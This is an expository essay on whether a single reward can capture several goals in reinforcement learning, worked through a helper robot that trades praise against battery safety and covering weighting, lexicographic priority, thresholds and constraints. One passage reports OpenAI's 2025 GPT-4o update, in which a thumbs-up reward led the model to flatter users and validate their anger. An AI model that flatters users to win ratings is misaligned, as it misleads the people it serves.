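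Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if Harsanyi's Pareto conditions fail by at most some amount, the overall value stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities is also easier to defend for a robot than for a society, because people often disagree, but a robot can use the same estimates for all its needs.

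The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, so anyone can build the weights into the scales and then add, but the designer still has to decide how much praise a full battery is worth.

### What the weights have to carry

Once the designer has chosen the weights for social reward and the robot's internal needs, she can use Q-learning or any other standard algorithm unchanged, because the robot still learns from a single number. Choosing the weights also settles how the robot should trade one need against another before learning starts. When the person is upstairs and the charger is downstairs, the trained robot only has to compare the value of going up with the value of going down.

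The weights then decide what kind of robot she gets. Here are the totals for the three routines when praise and battery safety each have a weight of 0.5, first with praise on its original scale from 0 to 10, and then with the same praise reported on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Routine | Praise out of 10 | Praise out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 5 | 50 |
| Always stay at the charger | 5 | 5 |
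| Alternate between the two | 4 | 22 |

On the original scale, no choice of weights puts alternating first. Equal weights put it last, with the two extreme routines tied above it. The robot stays at the charger when the weight on praise is 0.49 and helps all day when it is 0.51. Raising the weight from 0.51 to 0.99 does not change what the robot does.

When praise is scored out of 100, helping all day wins easily, even though people are no more grateful and the battery is no safer. To restore the tie, the designer would have to weight praise at 1/11 and the battery at 10/11. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units, and whoever programmed the feedback screen may have chosen them without considering the battery.

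### How designers choose the weights

The simplest way for a designer to set the weights is to train the robot, watch what it does, adjust a weight and train it again. She can automate this by picking an overall score, such as the number of days before the robot breaks down or its owner returns it, then training copies with different weights and keeping the weights whose copies score best. Trying ten values for one weight takes ten training runs. With six rewards, there are five weights to vary relative to the sixth, and trying every combination of ten values for each takes 100,000 runs. To choose the overall score, she still has to decide how many days of service would make up for a disappointed owner.

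Evolution solved a similar problem for animals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites work by Singh and colleagues on the evolutionary origin of rewards. An animal that found company so rewarding that it forgot to eat would have left few descendants. But evolution took millions of years, and many animals died in the process.

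Developers of language models now routinely have to weigh several rewards, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes combining them into one weighted score as a standard approach. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the explanation doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

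Adding a new reward can shift the balance even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose the helper robot already earns spoken praise, and its designer adds a thumbs-up button that people use in the same way. If praise, the button and charging each have a weight of 0.5, helping all day scores 10 and charging all day scores 5. Adding the button doubles the effective weight on praise without giving the robot any new information.

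Weights matter less when improving one reward also improves the others. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for conversations such as negotiations, using another model's ratings of how well each remark served the speaker's goal, built the relationship and sought knowledge. They rescaled the ratings to a common range and averaged them. The model scored higher on reaching its conversational goals than one trained on the goal rating alone (7.81 against 7.21). Changing the weights made little difference, probably because training on any one rating also tended to improve the others. The helper robot's rewards conflict when the charger is downstairs, so its weights matter more.

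Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) studied rewards that do compete. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The usual training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each problem, adds up the rewards for each response, and reinforces those with above-average totals. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the model learned to write shorter responses but became less accurate.

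Reducing the weight on length should have helped, but cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty: being brief is much easier than being right, so the model collects the easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight. They got better results by paying the length reward only when the answer was also correct:

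| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, rewards added | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, rewards added | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this change, lowering the weight on length also had the expected steady effect. The result supports using a single reward, since the model still maximised one number. But it counts against simply adding the objectives, because the value of brevity now depended on correctness, a dependence that Harsanyi's theorem rules out for separate objectives.

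GDPO, the researchers' own method, corrects for differences in scale. Before adding the rewards, it converts each one to how far the response is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's typical spread. If the helper robot's three routines formed such a group, helping and charging would each score about 0.13 and alternating about −0.26, whether people gave praise out of 10 or out of 100. But this correction also magnifies small differences. If the three routines left the battery at 10, 9.9 and 9.8, that trivial gap would have as much influence as the whole range of praise.

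Two further methods address problems with adding rewards under fixed weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps large-scale rewards from dominating small ones when training scales its updates. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training because a model may master one reward long before another.

### The case for keeping the rewards separate

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a vector reward with one entry, so a method for vector rewards also works for single ones, but the converse isn't true. They add that some priorities and compromises can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

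If a designer's preferences satisfy the five conditions and never change, a single reward can express them, and a list of rewards can't give the robot a better goal. But the list contains more information, which becomes useful if her preferences change.

Suppose the owner hurts her back and can no longer carry a dead robot to its charger, so the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.3 for praise and 0.7 for the battery. If the robot has stored separate praise and battery scores for each routine, it can calculate the new totals of 3, 7 and 4 and stay at the charger that same day. If it has stored only the old totals of 5, 5 and 4, it can't work out the new ones and has to learn again from the new reward, and its battery may run out before it does.

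A defender of the single reward could make the weights part of the state and train the robot with many different values. Hamidi and Deacon accept that the state can absorb weights that depend on context. A robot trained this way could also adapt at once, but only to weights like those it had trained with, and its designer would have to foresee the need for that training. Keeping the scores separate gives the robot the extra work of learning about routines it would never choose under its current weights.

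Separate scores also help people investigate mistakes. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with one reward can explain a bad decision only by reporting that it expected that choice to earn the most reward, while an agent with several can show how it traded one reward against another. This helps an owner who disagrees with the balance an engineer chose before the robot left the factory.

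Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less decisive. Animals have separate mechanisms for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which work on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Animals have several mechanisms for salt alone, including taste receptors and sensors that monitor the blood. One brain region may convert all these signals to a single scale of value, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that the conversion changes with the animal's condition, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

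A changing exchange rate between food and water is evidence against giving them fixed weights, but not against combining them into a single reward. The drive's exchange rate between charge and company also changes, and its reward is still a single number. Hamidi and Deacon, who criticize the reward hypothesis, agree that having several drives doesn't refute it. They think the real difficulty is that crossing some bodily limits is lethal, so an animal has to stay within them rather than trade them off against other needs.

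Another possible answer, from Silver and colleagues, is that an agent can form its own sub-goals. A squirrel that maximises only its satiation still has to learn to find nuts, hide them and remember where they are. In the same way, a robot rewarded only with praise may learn to look after its battery. Suppose it has enough charge to talk for five more steps or to reach its charger, but not both. Talking earns 1 per step. Going to charge takes five steps and then lets it talk for 20. At a discount factor of 0.9, talking now is worth about 4.1 and charging first about 5.2, so the robot charges. It does this although nobody has given it a reward for charging or chosen a weight for the battery.

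Rewarding only praise avoids the problem of choosing weights, but the robot then values its battery only as a means to praise. At a discount factor of 0.5, talking now is worth about 1.9 and charging first is worth about 0.06, so the robot talks until its battery runs out. It would also have no reason to charge if its owner never praised it.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent could develop its own internal rewards while maximising a single external one. Selection for reproduction similarly produced animals that enjoy food and company. But an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, and they think it more practical to build in the separate rewards that designers already know about than to leave the agent to develop them.

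## What a single reward cannot express

A designer may find that no weighting of praise and battery safety produces the robot behavior she wants. Sometimes a reward that takes the robot's past into account solves the problem, but for some goals no single reward works.

### A balanced routine that no weights select

Suppose the helper robot's owner likes the alternating routine best, because she wants some help and a working robot every day. No choice of weights ranks that routine first. One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme routines scores at least 5, while alternating scores 4.

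*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner might prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. But if that site is poor enough, no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable of the three.

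Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to dents in the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without losing on another. On a graph of praise against battery safety, the extreme routines are at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and alternating falls short of the straight line between them. A weighted sum can't select a point inside a dent. If the robot wasted less time travelling, so that alternating scored 6 on both goals, the point would lie beyond the line and equal weights would select it.

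The best reply is that the owner has overlooked a policy in which the robot tosses a coin each morning, then helps all day on heads and charges all day on tails. Its scores would average 5 and 5, both higher than alternating achieves. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when policies can involve chance, the averages they can achieve form a shape with no dents, so weighted sums can find every policy on the front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that if the owner's overall score depends on the averages and rises whenever one of them improves, the best policy mixes at most as many fixed policies as there are objectives, which is two for praise and battery safety.

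However, the weights give the robot no reason to prefer tossing the coin. At equal weights, helping every day, charging every day and tossing a coin all score 5. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that no Markovian reward makes a randomised policy the only best one. For example, no such reward can require an agent to play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

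The coin toss also fails to give the owner what she asked for, which was a robot that helps her and looks after its battery every day. On heads, the robot neglects its battery, and on tails, it doesn't help her.

### Judging the average or judging each day

The owner and the defender of the coin toss disagree about when to apply her preferences. Let her utility be the lower of the two scores, so that a plan is only as good as the need it serves worse. She could apply this to the average scores over many days, or to each day's scores before averaging:

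| Plan | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility of a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay at the charger | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between the two | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin each morning | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best plan by one measure and ties for worst by the other. With a weighted sum, the last two columns would always match, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. No choice of weights can therefore capture the difference between an owner who cares about the long run and one who cares about each day.

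In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe when each measure makes sense. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, so it should apply its utility to those averages. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about how it turns out, so the patient's utility should apply to each possible outcome.

A designer could also apply the utility at every time step and add up the results. This suits harm that happens all at once. In a car, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of a collision, and many light bumps don't add up to one crash. This method would not work for the helper robot, because in any given minute the robot is either helping or charging. The lower of its two scores is always 0, so every plan in the table would get a total of 0.

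All three timescales can matter in the same problem. Mertens and colleagues imagine three employees who share three tasks with toxic substances. Skill reduces exposure, so the most skilled employee receives an average dose of 17.5 from a day on the worst task, while the next most skilled receives 28. In their model, harm rises most steeply at around 25 for a single day and 400 for a month. The most skilled employee can safely do the worst task on any one day, but 30 days of it add up to 525. Handing the task over for a day lowers that employee's monthly total but exposes a colleague to a dangerous daily dose. Mertens and colleagues argue that no current method optimises for all these effects together.

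A robot has similar timescales. Letting the battery run flat may damage it within hours, while a friendship with its owner develops over months. The coin toss is a good plan if the battery lasts several days and the owner is happy with company every other day. If the battery lasts only one day, the robot will run out of power by the evening whenever the coin lands heads.

An owner who judges each day separately can still use a single reward if the robot remembers its running totals of praise and battery safety for that day. At each step, the reward is any increase in the lower total. Suppose the robot has collected 4 points of praise and 1 of battery safety. Another point of battery safety raises the lower total from 1 to 2 and earns a reward of 1, but another point of praise earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the day's rewards add up to the lower of the two final totals. Alternating earns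 4, and every other plan in the table earns 0.

The running total here is the one that *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds to the agent's state under the name "stock". With discounting, the agent updates its stock c after each reward r by

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 from the last step counts as 10 now, because a reward of 10 now was worth 9 one step earlier. The researchers also showed that an agent can learn with such a state. They trained a single agent to play Pong, and it could finish with various scores specified in advance, which an agent that only maximised points would have no reason to do.

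### When any single reward reduces to weights

When weights fail, a designer could still try a more complicated formula for the single reward, but Skalse and Abate prove that, under certain conditions, this wouldn't help.

They consider an environment with several rewards that share a discount factor, and a rule that ranks every policy by its expected returns on those rewards. Their Theorem 1 covers the case where a single Markovian reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, produces the same ranking of every policy. The ranking must then also come from a weighted sum:

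R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The proof starts with a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. If a robot charges now and again two steps later, and γ is 0.9, charging has a count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The return on any Markovian reward is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by its count. If two policies have the same expected praise and the same expected battery safety, the rule must rank them equally, because it uses nothing else, so the single reward must give them equal returns. A sum of this form that stays the same whenever praise and battery safety do must be a weighted combination of the two.

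This resembles Harsanyi's argument for weights, which also assumes that two options tie overall if they tie on every separate score. But Harsanyi's theorem requires preferences over every possible gamble, while Skalse and Abate's requires preferences only over the gambles that some policy in the environment can produce.

Under any single reward, therefore, a fair coin toss between two policies scores exactly halfway between their scores. Many sensible rules score the coin toss differently. Under a worst-case rule, which ranks policies by their lower average, always helping and always charging both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores 5. Under a threshold rule that counts how many averages reach 4, the two extremes score 1 each and the coin toss scores 2. A single reward that gave the two extremes equal returns would have to give the coin toss the same return.

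Less obviously, a weighted sum cannot express strict priority. Suppose the designer wants battery safety to come first, with praise only breaking ties. A weight of 0.7 on battery safety and 0.3 on praise ranks charging, alternating and helping in the right order, with scores of 7, 4 and 3. But a robot that charges on a random 39% of days and helps on the rest averages 3.9 in battery safety and 6.1 in praise, while alternating scores 4 on both. Strict priority ranks this robot below alternating, but the weighted sum ranks it above, by 4.56 to 4. Raising the battery weight to 0.96 corrects this, but a robot that charges on 39.99% of days would still score higher than alternating unless the weight were above 0.9995. For any battery weight below 1, some policy falls so slightly short of alternating on battery safety that its extra praise gives it a higher total.

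Skalse and Abate prove that strict priority, worst-case rules, thresholds and constraints all fail in this way, except where the rule is trivial. For example, if the praise score were always lower than the battery score, the worst-case rule would be the same as maximising praise.

### How much of the ranking matters

These results concern the ranking of all policies. If the designer only needs one deterministic policy to be the best, and that policy depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. She can give a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. If the state includes the time of day, this reward makes alternating the best routine.

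To write this reward, she must already know the right policy, which usually removes the reason for having the robot learn. The reward also penalizes all mistakes equally. A robot loses 1 whether it starts lunch a minute late or rolls past its charger with an almost empty battery. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly as well.

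But ranking every policy is a demanding standard. A robot in training will never try anything close to most of them, and a battery weight of 0.7 ranks the three original routines in the same order as strict priority. The theorem rules out translating these rules exactly into a single reward, but a rough translation may still produce good behaviour. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse an agent could do with a rough translation.

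Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a result for a standard between these two. The designer sorts the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the reward only has to give every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. In any finite environment, there is at least one sorting for which no Markovian reward can do this.

The earlier goal of helping for half the day and charging for the other half, in either order, shows why. Together, the two acceptable days include one morning and one afternoon of each activity. So do the two unacceptable days, when the robot does only one activity all day. If the reward depends only on the time of day and the activity, both pairs have the same total return, so the acceptable days can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable days. As before, the designer can solve this by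 recording the morning's activity in the state.

### Attitudes to risk

Silver and colleagues claimed that a single reward can capture attitudes to risk, among other things. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 limits this claim. In their example, a cautious designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as its square root. With the square root, the certain return has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble's utility averages about 1.66.

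To maximise this utility, a robot would have to value each point of praise according to how much praise it already had. The first point raises the square root from 0 to 1, while the tenth raises it from 3 to about 3.16. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this difference. Theorem 2 applies to every such case when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of events in the same order, their returns differ only by rescaling and shifting. No Markovian reward can therefore turn a return into its square root, or into any of the standard cautious utilities.

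Skalse and Abate point out an exception for environments that branch like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. There, a designer can choose a reward that produces any utility she likes, because the state already reveals everything that has happened. The exception shows that the robot was missing a memory of its past rewards.

### Praise now, maintenance later

A robot that discounts praise faster than its own upkeep can keep putting the upkeep off. Pitis gives an example in which this leads a person who can work or play each day to the worst plan available. The same numbers fit a robot that can chat for praise or do maintenance.

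A day of chatting earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of maintenance earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The designer adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chat every day | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Do maintenance every day | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Chat once, then do maintenance | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Chat twice, then do maintenance | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

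The robot chooses to chat today and start maintenance tomorrow. The next day, it faces the same table, so it chats again. It therefore chats every day, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans.

Today, the robot values tomorrow's chat at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's maintenance at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to do maintenance. When tomorrow comes, the chat is worth 0.5 and the maintenance only 0.3, so the robot prefers to chat.

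Pitis proves that this problem has no general solution with fixed weights. He requires the preferences for each objective, and the overall preferences, to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and to be consistent over time, so that today's preference about tomorrow's action matches tomorrow's. Options that tie on every objective must tie overall, and each objective must have some influence. The method must also work whatever the preferences for each objective are. If the robot has at least three policies to choose from, none of them a mixture of the other two, no overall preference can meet all these requirements.

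The central step compares two futures that differ only in praise. Viewed from one day earlier, the difference in their value is multiplied by the praise discount factor, so the overall discount factor must equal the one for praise. By the same reasoning, applied to two futures that differ only in maintenance, it must also equal the one for maintenance. It can't equal both if the two discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9.

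Using a single discount factor is the easiest fix, but it changes the goal. If both factors were 0.9, a day of chatting would be worth 0.5 and a day of maintenance 0.3, whichever day it was, so the robot would chat forever. If the designer raised the weight on maintenance enough to prevent this, the robot would never chat. No shared factor makes it best to chat once and then switch to maintenance.

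Pitis solves this by letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Starting from 1 and 1, the weights after a day are 0.5 for praise and 0.9 for maintenance. Chatting is then worth 0.25 and maintenance 0.27, as the robot expected the day before, so it keeps to its plan. Storing the whole history would make the number of states grow very quickly, but this method needs only one extra number per objective. When the discount factors are fixed, that number depends only on how much time has passed, so the agent could track time instead.

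The repaired robot is consistent, but it may be following the wrong priorities. After a month, the weight on praise has fallen to about a fifty-millionth of the weight on maintenance. If the robot moved in with a lonely new owner, it would keep doing maintenance because it would still be following its first day's priorities. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and argues against relying on strict consistency over long periods. One compromise is to reset the weights occasionally. Chatting once and then doing maintenance for 30 days is worth about 3.09, which is already more than maintenance alone is worth, whatever happens afterwards. Another is to blend the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step, so that the first day's influence fades. Pitis leaves open how to choose the overall discount factor because he regards this as a question about values.

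### Survival limits

A robot's battery can drain gradually, but a flat one may end the robot's working life. Hamidi and Deacon illustrate the lethal limits that animals face with the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget".

For the robot, this is the safety rule described earlier, which is to earn as much praise as possible while keeping the chance of a flat battery to at most 5%. That rule violates independence, because a coin toss that sometimes sends the robot to its charger instead can make a forbidden plan acceptable. Any single reward maximised on average satisfies independence, because a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no such reward can represent this kind of goal.

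They add that the best policy may have to involve chance, which a single reward never requires. In the earlier example, one plan earns 10 in praise with an 8% risk and the other earns 4 with no risk. The robot does best by following the risky plan on a random 62.5% of days and the safe one on the rest. This earns 7.75 on average and brings the risk to exactly 5%.

Suppose the designer tries to get this behaviour from a penalty for a flat battery:

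| Penalty | Risky plan | Safe plan | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 | Takes the risky plan every day |
| 75 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 | Has no preference |
| 100 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 | Takes the safe plan every day |

The right mixture is among the best policies only when the penalty is 75. At that penalty, taking the risky plan every day scores equally well, even though it breaks the rule.

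A risk budget can also violate continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst plans to be exactly as good as a plan ranked between them. Suppose the budget is 5%, the best plan carries a risk of exactly 5%, the worst carries 8%, and a safe plan ranks between them. Any gamble between the best and worst plans exceeds the budget, however small the chance of the worst, so the designer would always choose the safe plan over the gamble.

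A defender of the single reward can argue that the budget is a poor statement of what the designer wants. Suppose she accepts a coin toss between the risky plan and a day at the charger because the overall risk is 4%. If the coin lands on the risky plan, her robot faces an 8% risk, and by her own rule she would call it back. If she really cares about the cost of a ruined battery, she could work out that cost and use it as a penalty, and her choices before and after the toss would agree. Bowling and colleagues also take the violation to show that such goals don't always fit their definition of a goal.

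This defence is convincing for a battery that the owner can replace for a known price. It is weaker when nobody can name a price, as with an animal's death or the failure of a robot that keeps a patient alive. Yet an animal risks death each time it leaves its burrow to eat, so it behaves as though it can trade some chance of survival for food. The reversal is certain once the designer insists on a budget, but whether she should do so depends on what happens when the agent crosses the limit.

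Another kind of safety rule concerns what the robot could do. For example, a designer might want it always to be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there. Skalse and Abate call such goals "modal" and prove that an ordinary reward can express them in any particular environment. In a house she knows, the designer can list every spot from which the robot can reach the charger and penalise the rest. But no single ordinary reward expresses the rule in every environment. If the robot moves to a house where a door locks behind it, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that would learn how reachable its charger is and use that estimate in its reward, but did not build it.

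### Goals that can't be compared

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that the reward hypothesis fails because some goals do not rank all outcomes. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and neither is a better solution to staying alive. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, is such a goal. If so, it violates completeness, and no single reward can represent it.

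This is harder to accept than the argument about budgets. Grass and grasshoppers are different organisms, and the lack of a ranking between them doesn't show that one grasshopper can't rank its own possible futures. Hamidi and Deacon also describe persistence as a threshold that an organism either meets or misses, which is already a complete ranking with two levels. A designer could score survival as 1 and death as 0, and an agent that maximised its average score would maximise its chance of surviving.

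They could reply that a threshold leaves the many ways of surviving unranked rather than ranking them equally. The practical question is whether a particular designer's preferences have such gaps. A designer asked to compare a month of comforting a grieving person with a year of the robot's working life might have no answer. Any single reward would still imply a comparison between the two, and the robot would act on it.

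### Which limits memory removes

Bowling and colleagues' analysis shows when memory can help. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions guarantee a reward for each step, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. If the state contains enough of that history, the reward becomes Markovian, so memory lets a reward express preferences that violate only the condition on time. Memory doesn't help with preferences that violate any of the other four, because maximising an average utility satisfies those four however much the agent remembers.

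| Goal | Condition it breaks | What the robot would have to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Serve both needs each day | Time | The day's running totals |
| Prefer reliable praise to a gamble | Time | Praise so far |
| Help for half the day, in either order | Time | The morning's activity |
| Discount praise faster than maintenance | Time | One number per objective |
| Make the lower long-run average as high as possible | Independence | Memory doesn't help |
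| Put the battery first and let praise break ties | Continuity | Memory doesn't help |
| Keep the average risk within 5% | Independence and continuity | Memory doesn't help |
| Leave some outcomes unranked | Completeness | Memory doesn't help |

The first and fifth goals differ only in when the owner applies her utility. A robot can remember what has happened today and reward itself accordingly, but it cannot remember an average over all the days that might have happened, because that average is not part of any one history.

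One of Bowling and colleagues' examples belongs partly in each half of the table. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its goal penalises variance heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the condition on time, and an agent that remembers what it first received can indeed learn this behaviour from a single reward. But the goal as a whole also breaks independence. Suppose the score is the average minus three times the variance. A certain 1 then scores higher than a certain 0. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the outcome is replaced with 0. The certain 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the certain 0 still scores 0. The preference has reversed, so a single reward cannot reproduce the whole ranking, however much the agent remembers.

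Even where memory works, the robot needs a short summary of its past. A complete record of whether it helped or charged in each hour of a day has 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible values, and the robot would have to learn what to do after each. Two running totals from 0 to 10, in whole points, have only 121 possible combinations and contain all the information about the past that the daily goal requires. If the designer's preferences depended on the exact order of events, the robot would need the complete record.

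## Priorities, constraints and bounded utilities

If no single reward captures a designer's goal, she can keep praise and battery safety as separate rewards and change the rule that compares them. She can put one need first, set a limit that the robot must respect, or make each further point of praise count for less than the one before. These rules need their own learning algorithms because, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, they generally have no equivalent single reward.

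### Putting one need first

Under strict priority, the robot maximizes battery safety and uses praise only to choose between equally safe options. Researchers call this ordering lexicographic because the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only if the first letters match.

In the algorithm of Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a separate set of action values for each reward. To choose an action, it finds the highest battery value and discards every action that falls more than a tolerance τ below it. It then does the same with praise among the remaining actions, and picks at random if several are left. During training it also tries a random action now and then. Suppose the helper robot has learned these values:

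| Action | Battery value | Praise value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the charger | 10 | 0 |
| Tidy the hall around the charger | 9.8 | 3 |
| Go upstairs to chat | 6 | 8 |

With no tolerance, the robot stays at the charger. With a tolerance of 0.5, it tidies the hall, and with 4.5, it goes upstairs. Some tolerance is necessary because learned values contain errors. Without it, a robot that estimated two equally safe actions at 10 and 9.99 would choose between them based on that meaningless difference, and praise would almost never affect its choice.

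The learning rule changes too. Suppose the robot earns 1 point of praise and then faces the choice in the table, with a discount factor of 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning would set the target for praise at 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. But with a tolerance of 0.5, the robot will not go upstairs, so lexicographic Q-learning uses the highest praise among the actions the robot might still take, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

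Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds the lexicographically best policy in a finite environment with bounded rewards and discount factors below 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the return on the top reward ends up at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot could therefore lose up to 5 points of battery safety at γ = 0.9, and 50 at γ = 0.99, because it can give up half a point at every step.

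A robot arm that can move at any speed in any direction has too many actions to list and discard. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, apply the ranking to changes in the policy instead. For each need, their method computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's adjustable numbers would improve that need fastest. If following the praise gradient g₂ would reduce battery safety, whose gradient is g₁, the method removes the harmful part:

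d = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/|g₁|²) g₁

Suppose the policy has two adjustable numbers. Battery safety improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and praise in the direction (−1, 2). The formula gives (0, 2), which increases praise and, for a small enough step, leaves battery safety unchanged. If the two directions were exactly opposite, the formula would give zero and learning would stall, so Qiu and colleagues sometimes train on only the higher-ranked needs. In simulated navigation tasks, their method did better than two earlier ones that require thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards, including the projection method from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

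Language models can also learn from ranked objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from several specialist models. When the student's answer falls short on more than one objective, the specialist for the highest-ranked of those objectives supplies the correction. The method then changes any part of the correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

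### Needs that can be satisfied

Strict priority can make the helper robot charge far more than it needs to. Of its three routines, the robot chooses charging all day, because that gives a battery score of 10, while alternating gives only 4. A threshold prevents this by treating all scores at or above a chosen level as equally good. With a threshold of 4, charging all day and alternating both pass, so the robot alternates because that earns more praise, which no choice of weights could make it do.

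A tolerance is measured from the best score available, whereas a threshold is fixed. If an old battery could never score above 3, a score of 2.5 would be enough with a tolerance of 0.5, but a threshold of 4 would keep the robot at its charger permanently.

Several researchers have built agents based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory that people attend to basic needs such as food and safety before belonging and esteem. The simulated agent in *Machine Love* (2023) pursues the most basic need that is below a threshold. Once it finds a square that meets this need, it stays until the need is completely satisfied or a more basic one becomes urgent. It helps to set the level for stopping well above the level for starting, because a robot that started charging at 20% and stopped at 21% would spend its day going back and forth to the charger.

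For rescue robots, *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (2020) puts safety first, including the safety of people, followed by energy and other basic needs, then the abilities a task requires, the team, and learning. Yang (2023), in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems*, gives a formula for each level of this hierarchy. The one for basic needs is

N_b = Σ Bᵢ × P(Bᵢ | X, T, N_s)

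Here Bᵢ is the utility of a feature such as the energy level, and P is its probability given the robot's state X, its task T and its safety needs N_s. Including N_s makes basic needs conditional on safety but doesn't determine what the robot should do when safety and energy favour different actions. Yang does not test the hierarchy.

A later paper, *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024), also starts from Maslow but calculates reward as a weighted sum of each need's current utility, with weights the agent learns. Yang reports better results than four standard algorithms on a video-game platform. However, one version of the agent chooses whichever weights it expects to produce the most reward. If praise has a utility of 9, battery safety has a utility of 1 and the weights must sum to 1, equal weights give a reward of 5, while putting all the weight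 on praise gives 9. The robot would then give its battery the least weight when the battery was low, the reverse of what a hierarchy of needs should achieve.

### Maximising praise within a limit

Another option is to maximise praise while keeping battery safety above a fixed level. A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and a limit on the average of each of the others. For the robot, with J for an average score and c for the required level, the problem is to

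maximise J_praise(π) subject to J_battery(π) ≥ c

The usual way to solve this is to combine the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_praise(π) + λ(J_battery(π) − c)

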